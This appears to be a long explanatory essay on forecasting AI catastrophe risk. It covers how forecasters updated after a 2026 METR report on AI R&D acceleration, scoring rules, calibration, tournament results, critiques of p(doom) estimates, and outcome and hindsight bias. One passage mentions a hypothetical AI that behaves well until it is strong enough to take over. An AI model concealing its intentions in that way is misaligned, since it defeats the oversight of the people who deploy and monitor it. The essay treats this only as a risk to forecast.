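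Readers also have to trust judgements based on evidence they cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who trusts METR's judgement should revise her forecast further than the published numbers alone would justify, but probably not as far as if she had seen all the evidence.

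How far a forecast should move depends mostly on what the forecaster had expected. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year at 3%. She thinks the risk is 6% if AI has already doubled the pace of progress and 2% if it hasn't, and she gives the doubling a 25% chance. If a report raises her probability of the doubling to 80%, her risk estimate should rise to 5.2%. If she says 10% instead, she must also have changed her mind about how dangerous a doubling is, because even certainty about the doubling would only have raised her estimate to 6%.

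Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that little in the report was surprising. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Lab employees had been saying as much for months, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He made only minor updates. He thought larger updates were probably wise, but that they showed an earlier mistake.

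That is too harsh as a general rule, since even a perfect forecaster will make a large update when something unlikely happens. By Mowshowitz's own account, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. METR also found that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Somebody who had relied on that report could reasonably have been surprised in November.

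In another post that month, Mowshowitz wrote that there had been "too much updating", and that only part of it was people catching up after updating too little before. Catching up is reasonable, because someone who ignored good evidence in August should still take it into account in November. Mowshowitz doesn't say how large the remaining excess was or how he identified it, so his claim is hard to check. It is plausible, though, because people who update on a report and again on their friends' reactions to it count the report twice.

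The same problem arises with the other evidence from that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share its agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, though humans remained central to the work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) drew a similar conclusion about public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Someone who had already accepted that AI was doubling Anthropic's pace should have expected news of this kind and updated much less on it.

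The most prominent revision was Paul Christiano's. Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) reports that he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10–20%, and the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at up to 50%. Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* reports that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" without giving a number, and that his forecast for the full automation of AI research ranged from several months to several years.

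After METR's report, Paul Christiano said that the risk over the next year is more like 10% than 1%, as quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He attributed his recent change of view to AI's performance on research in mathematics and computer science, and to the reports from METR and Anthropic.

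Christiano's estimates don't imply a 30% risk from superintelligence (10% divided by a third), because only the one-in-three chance is conditional on no slowdown. He thinks the risk without a slowdown is significantly above 10%.

Most of the change in Christiano's forecast since 2023 seems to concern timing. In the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the interviewer Rob Wiblin reports that Christiano thinks a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast as they could. That is about the same probability he gave in 2023, though under a different condition. Christiano says the most obvious way he has been wrong is that AI has moved much faster than he anticipated.

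Small differences in his wording are poor evidence that he revised his forecast again. In his lectures, he spoke of "material risk" within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). On the podcast, he described a "pretty severe risk" over the next 6–12 months. Someone tracking his views through headlines might record a six-month change when he had only phrased the same view differently.

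### A review routine

To avoid these problems, a forecaster can keep a simple log. The licensing forecaster might review her estimate every three months and whenever one of her chosen signs appears. Fixed dates matter because the absence of news is usually easier to miss than bad news. If she reviewed her estimate only after something dramatic, she might never notice that six months had passed without an agreement.

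At each review, she notes how alarmed she feels before she writes down a number. Then she explains any change in the number and says whether it came from new evidence, the correction of an old mistake or a change in the question. Her first year might look like this.

| Review | Risk with the law | Reason for the change | Alarm out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the vote | 13.0% | First estimate | 4 |
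| Month 3 | 13.6% | No agreement yet | 8 (a researcher's resignation went viral that week) |
| Month 6 | 14.5% | No agreement yet | 3 |
| Month 9 | 8.0% | The governments signed in month 8 | 5 |

Her alarm doubled in the first three months and then fell by more than half, while her estimate rose by less than a point each time. If she had written 20% in month 3 and could give no reason except the resignation, the alarm column would suggest that the extra points came from her alarm. The resignation might be evidence if the researcher had revealed something about the models or about how the rival was responding to the law, but the forecaster should then be able to say what the researcher revealed.

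A forecaster should keep her old log entries, including the embarrassing ones. Mowshowitz points out that even when a forecaster is well calibrated, events will usually happen later than the earliest median date she ever gave. Critics who remember only her most alarming forecast will judge her by it, and a full log lets her show what else she said.

Before closing the log, she should ask what she expects to write at the next review. In month 3, she would expect to write 8% if the governments sign and 14.5% if they don't, for a probability-weighted average of 13.6%. If that average is higher than the number she has just written, she should raise the number.

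## Scoring forecasts and learning from the scores

A year after the vote, the licensing forecaster will know whether the two governments signed a verification agreement. Her log has 45% beside that question, and a scoring rule turns the 45% and the result into a mark. If p is the probability she stated, the two most widely used rules are:

- Brier score: (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't.
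- Logarithmic score: −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

If the governments sign, her Brier score will be 0.30 and her logarithmic score 0.80. If they don't, the scores will be 0.20 and 0.60. Both scores are penalties, so lower is better.

### Why honesty pays

A simpler penalty would be the distance between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 100% or 0%. This table shows why forecasters avoid that penalty, by giving her average penalty if she believes 45% and reports a different number.

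| She reports | Distance | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.450 | 0.450 | Infinite |
| 20% | 0.470 | 0.310 | 0.847 |
| 45% | 0.495 | 0.248 | 0.688 |
| 70% | 0.520 | 0.310 | 0.823 |

Under the distance rule, each point she takes off her forecast helps her if there is no agreement, which she thinks slightly more likely, so she does best by saying 0%. The Brier score removes that temptation. Her average penalty for reporting r is:

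0.45(1 − r)² + 0.55r² = 0.2475 + (r − 0.45)²

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 45% chance of happening and reports a probability of r. Her expected Brier penalty, 0.45(1 − r)² + 0.55r², is lowest when r is 45%. Her expected logarithmic penalty is lowest where 0.45/r = 0.55/(1 − r), which also gives 45%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A proper rule doesn't ensure honest forecasts if a tournament pays only the winner, because exaggerating raises a forecaster's chance of finishing first as well as last.

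Here is how the two rules treat a sceptic who says 1% and a worrier who says 10%.

| | Says 1% | Says 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, event doesn't happen | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Brier, event happens | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 4.6 | 2.3 |

When the event doesn't happen, the sceptic scores slightly better under both rules. The difference in Brier score is about the same as the average penalty for forecasting 60% instead of 50% on a fair coin. Under the Brier score, one event that happens cancels the advantage the sceptic gains from about 17 that don't. Under the logarithmic score, it cancels the advantage from about 24.

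If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to use the "happens" rows. A forecaster who cares only about her published score therefore does best by forecasting 0%, whatever she believes, so neither rule is proper for this question.

Brier scores also come in two versions. The original version adds the penalty for "it happens" to the penalty for "it doesn't", which doubles every score, so scores from different tournaments are directly comparable only if they use the same version. The ratio of two groups' scores in the same tournament is safer to use because doubling both scores doesn't change it. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for regular forecasters', so the superforecasters' score is about a quarter lower.

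### Scoring a forecast with two peaks

The licensing forecaster can't directly score her 4% and 22%, because nobody will observe a risk. She can score a quantity that should also cluster around two values, such as the share of the world's largest training runs covered by matching licence rules three years after the vote. Suppose her forecast for that share has two peaks, while a colleague's has one.

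| Share of training runs covered | Forecaster | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5% | 5% |
| 20–40% | 40% | 20% |
| 40–60% | 10% | 50% |
| 60–80% | 40% | 20% |
| 80–100% | 5% | 5% |

If a contest asked for a single number and scored it by squared error, both forecasters should answer 50%. Both would also give a 50% chance that the rules will cover more than half of the runs, so that yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish them either.

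The logarithmic score does. It depends only on the probability each gave to the range containing the result. If the share is 30%, her penalty is −ln(0.40) = 0.92 and his is −ln(0.20) = 1.61. If it is 50%, hers is 2.30 and his is 0.69.

The ranked probability score also gives credit for near misses. For each dividing line (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), it treats "the result is below this line" as a separate forecast, then adds up the four Brier scores. With a result of 30%, she scores 0.51 and her colleague 0.63. With a result of 50%, she scores 0.41 and he scores 0.13.

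A forecaster who predicts two peaks with a gap between them gets a better score when the result falls in the gap than when it lands on one of the peaks, because the middle is fairly close to both. The rule is still proper: if her beliefs are right, her own forecast will score 0.59 on average, which is better than her colleague's 0.67. But the logarithmic score is more suitable for someone who mainly wants to know whether she was right about the gap. The ranges should be fixed in advance, since wide ranges can hide the peaks.

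### Reading a calibration table

A calibration table groups a forecaster's resolved claims by the probability she gave and compares that probability with the group's hit rate, the share of claims that came true. The numbers in this one are invented. The last column shows the range within two standard errors of the stated probability, where a well-calibrated forecaster's hit rate would usually fall.

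| Stated probability | Claims | Came true | Hit rate | Usual range if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 15% | 1–19% |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | 33% | 13–47% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 28–72% |
| 70% | 36 | 29 | 81% | 55–85% |
| 90% | 40 | 31 | 78% | 81–99% |

Only the last row is clear evidence of a problem. She seems overconfident when she says 90%, and should probably say closer to 80% in similar cases. Even that isn't certain, because a calibrated forecaster with five rows has about a one-in-five chance of at least one falling outside its range.

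The 70% row looks almost as bad, with an 11-point gap, but 36 claims are too few to establish that the gap is real. The standard error of a hit rate h from n claims is √(h(1 − h)/n). For a hit rate of 80% this is 0.4/√n, so separating 80% from 70% by two standard errors takes 64 claims, or about 15 months for someone who resolves one 70% claim a week. Separating 75% from 70% takes 300 claims, or nearly six years.

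She would need more than 64 claims to be confident of noticing the gap, because if her long-run rate is 80%, chance will put her observed rate below 80% about half the time. She would need even more if the claims tend to succeed or fail together.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about doom

Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within a year or so. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is far shorter than the horizon of a forecast about 2100. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) also describes excellent forecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term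 questions.

Over a short period, a less accurate forecaster can get a better score. If a kind of disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years pass without one. In that case, someone who said 0% every year would score better than someone who correctly said 2%.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct test, because the same people answered short-run questions and estimated the risk of extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did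 far better than educated members of the public.

Neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suits both algorithms. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that even the median beat the trend-extending algorithm.

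Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
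| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results come largely from the rapid improvement of language models, so together they probably justify multiplying the odds on the experts' view of AI, relative to the superforecasters', by a factor closer to the two to four that each would justify alone. If the results were independent, the factor would be about 65.

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI.

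Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, including extinction, so neither people who are worried about AI nor sceptics can claim that better forecasters share their view. But with only 38 questions, luck accounts for part of each person's score, which makes any real correlation look smaller. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

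Experts on the LEAP panel have since made the same kind of error. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had each solved one and together had solved three. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the experts did miss, but the score is an imprecise measure of how far off they were.

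Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes two explanations for such misses. One is that forecasters made a single large error about progress since 2022, so they could be about right from now on. The other is that the usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting slightly works badly for AI, and that extending a few broad trends has worked better.

The second explanation would matter more for doom estimates. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a much higher chance of extinction when they assumed very powerful AI would arrive, so if they underestimate progress, their overall estimate is too low by their own reasoning. The results are much weaker evidence about how dangerous such AI would be, which is the main point of disagreement.

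### Scoring one group against another

Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser score forecasters without waiting for the outcome. In a simple version, the organiser divides them into two groups that can't communicate and scores each person on how closely they predict the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and honestly, the best way to predict its median is to forecast the event itself as accurately as they can.

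In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that the method produced forecasts as good as traditional scoring did in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. The tournament used it too, but they doubt that it works for forecasting extinction. The method assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say.

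The tournament's published results now make it easier for forecasters to predict their peers' answers. Suppose a superforecaster privately thinks the chance of extinction is 5%, but knows that her peers last settled on 0.38%. If she expects the new group to stay near that figure, reciprocal scoring rewards her for giving a similar one. A repeat tournament could then produce closer agreement even if no one had learned anything about the risk.

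People who are good at predicting their peers' answers may have no special insight into the subject. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems with experiences of their own, checked whether respondents' skill at predicting their own expertise group's answers correlated with their other answers. Four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. Better predictors tended to expect digital minds to multiply faster, but their other beliefs were much like everyone else's.

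Reciprocal scoring is probably still better than no incentive, especially the first time a group answers a question. It encourages people to think carefully, but a high score isn't evidence that someone's estimate of doom is right.

### Small disasters as a guide to large ones

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook collects forecasts from AI forecasters about disasters of many sizes. Harford reports that they put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They give an 8.5% chance to a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. Nobody can check these figures soon, but the forecasters could build up a record on the smaller disasters within a few years.

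Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids in a similar way. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relationship between an asteroid's size and its frequency to estimate how often very large ones hit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this method for asteroids, though they reject doom probabilities.

With AI, the extrapolation would be far less certain. Suppose an AI disaster that kills at least a thousand people happens every five years, and disasters ten times as deadly happen a fifth as often. One that kills at least a billion would then happen about once in 78,000 years. If disasters ten times as deadly happen half as often instead, it would happen about once in 320 years. We could hardly tell which pattern is right from a few small disasters.

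Small and large disasters may also have different causes. The LEAP panel gave better-than-even odds to an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its members most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. The number of such accidents might help forecasters estimate the danger of a larger accident, but it would help little with the danger of an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, because such an AI might cause no small disasters beforehand.

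The evidence could also be slow to arrive. Both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. For the median expert, this implies about a 16% chance by 2031, so five years without such an event would be weak evidence against that forecast.

Forecasts about deaths are much easier to settle than forecasts about the "collapse of democratic norms", which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists as an example of catastrophic harm.

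The project can feasibly ask many such questions because it uses AI forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that AI systems are now about as accurate as skilled humans on the test introduced in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

Those results are for ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that they too have underestimated AI progress. The institute is now testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Skill at the game might not carry over to real governments.

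### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the probability it relied on, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

One way to support a forecast is to use past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is to use a tested model, as with asteroids, but nobody has one for AI. The last way is to point to the forecaster's good track record, but someone who predicts elections or exam scores well may not predict extinction well.

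They add that even a very long record wouldn't expose someone who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores better.

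Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a chance below 1%. A simpler test can detect exaggerated small risks when there are many rare events to ask about. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, she has probably been exaggerating, because a calibrated forecaster would see that only about 5% of the time. The harder problem is still whether skill at forecasting those events is evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

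Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, for two reasons. The stronger one is that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. The weaker one is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. They say an unsure forecaster should therefore answer near the top of her range, but she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the probabilities she considers, weighted by how plausible she finds each one. If she thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally plausible, she should say 3.7%, which is well above her middle value but is also the chance of catastrophe that her beliefs imply.

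In autumn 2026, when p(doom) was widely covered in the news, Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay with a new preface. They want policymakers to recognise that these probabilities, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, don't come from a validated method. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they don't oppose forecasting in general; Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

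The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar case, but objects more to how the numbers are used. It contrasts them with the merchant John Graunt's 1662 calculation that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six, which anyone could check against parish records. The essay argues that a p(doom) only has to be consistent with a person's other beliefs, so evidence can never correct it. It says people should stop multiplying p(doom) by billions of lives if it is a rough guide, and hold it to the usual standards if it is a serious input to policy.

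A forecaster can open her estimate of extinction risk to some correction by committing in advance to how particular events would change it, as the participants in McCaslin and colleagues' study did. Others can then hold her to that commitment. This tests only part of her view, because even if the events happen as often as she predicted, she may still be wrong about how much they matter for extinction.

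### Deciding without a trusted number

The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a probability still use one. Telling the Future says that whenever we make a decision, "we're implicitly forecasting what's likely to happen".

Suppose a safety measure costs £10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. If the government normally spends up to £2 million to save a life, the measure is worth buying when the risk is above 1 in 16,000. A minister who accepts those figures and rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were lower, even if she has never stated a p(doom).

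She also doesn't need a precise estimate. A range is enough if all of it lies on the same side of the threshold. If all the advisers she takes seriously put the risk between 0.1% and 20%, they agree about the measure even though their estimates differ by up to a factor of 200.

Sometimes a legislator can compare options without knowing the overall level of risk. The licensing forecaster puts the risk at 12% without the law, 4% if the law binds worldwide and 22% if it displaces development. The law therefore lowers the risk if its chance of binding is above 56%. That threshold stays the same even if she has exaggerated all three risks a hundredfold. The legislator can then concentrate on how other governments and companies will respond, for which past treaties and regulations provide at least some comparable cases.

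The Cosmos Institute replies that governments already act without such numbers. They prepare for pandemics by funding several approaches, choosing cheap, reversible measures, and asking for visible progress before spending more. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

This is good advice where such policies exist, but it doesn't cover the hard cases. A year-long halt to AI training might be well justified at a 10% risk and a serious mistake at 0.01%. Governments can also consult a long history of pandemics, even if they never turn it into a single probability. The Cosmos Institute concedes that findings about particular AI systems don't by themselves determine how to divide spending between AI safety and pandemic preparedness, and it doesn't offer another way to decide.

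Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts about existential risk are so unreliable. The essay doesn't answer this question. They place a greater burden of justification on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom, but that principle doesn't make their own claim about risk any more certain.

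The case for using probabilities has gaps too. Showing that the minister's decision implies a risk below 1 in 16,000 doesn't show that she is wrong. The assumption that the measure removes a tenth of the risk is as untested as any p(doom). With 800 million lives at stake, almost any measure that somebody believes in will pass the test. The comparison for the licensing law doesn't need an overall level of risk, but it relies on the ratios between 4%, 12% and 22%, which nobody can check either.

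The overall level of risk also matters again once the law has downsides. If the risks are a hundredth of what the forecaster thinks, a law that binds worldwide lowers the risk by 0.08 percentage points instead of 8, and the harm from delayed medicines could outweigh that. When the plausible range includes both figures, a legislator who votes for the law has to explain to the people it harms why she relied on the higher one. No forecaster's track record is yet enough to justify that choice.

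## Judging the decision afterwards

Suppose the legislature passes the licensing law with its one-year review clause. The forecaster put the risk of catastrophe at 10.2% with this version of the law and 12% with no law. If a catastrophe happens anyway, people will ask what went wrong, and that question could mean any of three things.

- **Outcome:** It was terrible, however carefully the legislature made its choice.
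- **Forecast:** It looks slightly worse than before, because the forecaster gave about 10% to something that happened, but one result is weak evidence against her.
- **Decision:** It may still have been right. On the best estimates the legislature had, passing the law was the safer option.

A careless decision can also turn out well. A legislature that passed the permanent version without reading any forecast would have accepted a 13% risk for no reason, but would still have an 87% chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

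The result of a decision is some evidence of how well the legislature made it, if an observer doesn't already know. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that the decision was careful and a 20% chance that it was careless. A careful decision would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a careless one a 20% risk. After a catastrophe, the probability he gives to the decision having been careful should fall from 80% to 67%. If there is no catastrophe, it should rise to 82%. If he could read everything the legislature knew when it voted, he wouldn't need the result to judge the decision.

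### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students read that he had the operation, then either that it succeeded or that it failed. They rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

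Each student saw both versions at separate times, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case.

| Who decided | 1988: success | 1988: failure | 2023: success | 2023: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
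| The patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The replication found a larger effect, though the change of design makes the sizes hard to compare, and it tested only this one story.

The two studies differ more in whether people thought the outcome should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said it shouldn't, yet those seven still rated successful decisions higher. In the replication, only 44 people said it shouldn't count. Those 44 also showed the bias, but most participants thought the outcome was relevant, so they were following their own standard when they rated successful decisions higher. A legislator who defends a sound decision that ended badly may therefore have to persuade the public that a decision should be judged separately from its outcome.

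Some participants may have suspected that the physician knew more than they were told. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey told people that the physician had no further information and didn't perform the operation. They also left out the decision ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. The bias remained, but it was only about 3 points on a scale from −30 to 30.

People also judge a decision by what would have happened otherwise. In an experiment with 40 people, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, participants rated his decision at 15.1 out of 30 if they read that the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 if they read that it would have paid $300. Across all the gambles, the result of the rejected option shifted ratings by about 5 points, half as much as the result of the chosen option did.

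Nobody learns what a rejected AI policy would have done, so people have to imagine it. Someone who is sure that a rejected treaty would have worked will probably judge the rejection harshly, and he will never see evidence that he was wrong.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know what happened, to overestimate how predictable it was. It distorts our view of the forecast, whereas outcome bias can distort our view of a decision even when we know the true odds.

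*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read that a particular outcome had occurred, which in most cases was false. All the students then gave a probability for each possible outcome, based on the account.

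| Outcome | Average from students told no outcome | Average from students told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran 24 such comparisons, using this war, a riot in Atlanta and two psychiatric cases. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

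Learning the outcome of a war can be a good reason to change one's mind about how such wars go. But Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. When others had to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

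FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work and two failures. The successful one, with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all the comparisons. The two failures have very similar titles and both looked at depressive symptoms, so they may share data.

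The effect of reading about an obscure war may therefore be small in some populations. Fischhoff reports in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases. He also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might reduce it.

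### Verdicts from a world that survived

Even a perfectly fair judge of AI policy will never see the alternative, and if the worst happens there will be no judge.

In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, traders bet on the result of a poll that the market's creator plans to hold in 2100. Philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences will say what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. A copy from September 2025 shows a price of 38%, but that number means very little with only 17 traders and a payout 75 years away.

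If people slow AI down and reach 2100 safely, experts may still disagree about whether the slowdown removed a large risk or the risk was always small.

The poll also leaves out every world in which the pessimists were right. Someone in 2023 might think AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a 1% risk of extinction, or hard to control, with an 89% risk. Her overall estimate is then 45%. Of 200 worlds that match her beliefs, about 90 would end in extinction, and nobody in those worlds could answer the poll.

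| | Worlds | Worlds that survive | Risk the survivors report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to control | 100 | 99 | 1% |
| AI is hard to control | 100 | 11 | 89% |

If the survivors in each world have learned which kind of world they live in and report its risk correctly, their average answer is about 10%. The average risk in the 90 worlds with no survivors was 88%. Her 45% estimate was right given what she knew, but in nine out of ten surviving worlds the experts will think she was wildly alarmist.

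This distortion is largest for forecasts with two peaks. The licensing forecaster's peaks are 4% and 22%. If the catastrophe is extinction, survivors would report 12.1% on average instead of 13%.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes a similar problem with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Scientists estimate how often these happen from records of past ones. But a disaster that wiped out all observers can't appear in those records, so the estimates for the worst disasters will be too low.

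One commenter on the Manifold question predicted enormous hindsight bias. Another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban missile crisis without much hindsight bias. The crisis is a fair example of people taking seriously a disaster that didn't happen, but nobody knows how likely that disaster was, so we can't tell how biased the estimates are.

The experts of 2100 could avoid the survivors' error by judging the decision only by what people knew in 2023, because that evidence was the same in all 200 worlds. But Fischhoff's students failed at a much easier version of this task. They couldn't set aside how a war ended, though they had learned it only a few minutes earlier.

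### The revocation of the 2023 executive order

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Two days after the 2024 election, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024). It expected minimal federal oversight and more regulation by American states and other governments. Six weeks later, an analyst in the Carnegie Endowment's *What’s Next for U.S. AI Policy?* (2024) was more reassuring, especially about the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested new models.

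Neither gave any probabilities, so we can't score them properly. This table marks which of their claims somebody could check.

| Prediction | Checkable? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Trump will repeal the order (both) | Yes | He revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| The Safety Institute's position "appears secure" (Carnegie Endowment) | Partly, since "secure" has no definition | Reports of planned mass layoffs; in June 2025 the government renamed it and gave it a new mission, but it kept testing models |
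| Repeal could disrupt or end the Institute's testing (Center for AI Policy) | No, since "could" allows for either result | As above |
| Export controls on China will probably gain momentum (Carnegie Endowment) | Yes, if we name the controls | The government restricted one Nvidia chip in April 2025, reversed itself that summer, and in December agreed to sales of a stronger chip |
| Companies are unlikely to abandon their voluntary commitments (Carnegie Endowment) | Only with a list of commitments | Leading companies were still testing unreleased models in 2026 |
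| States will regulate AI faster from 2025 (Center for AI Policy) | Yes, with a count of laws | California passed a law on the most powerful models in September 2025 |
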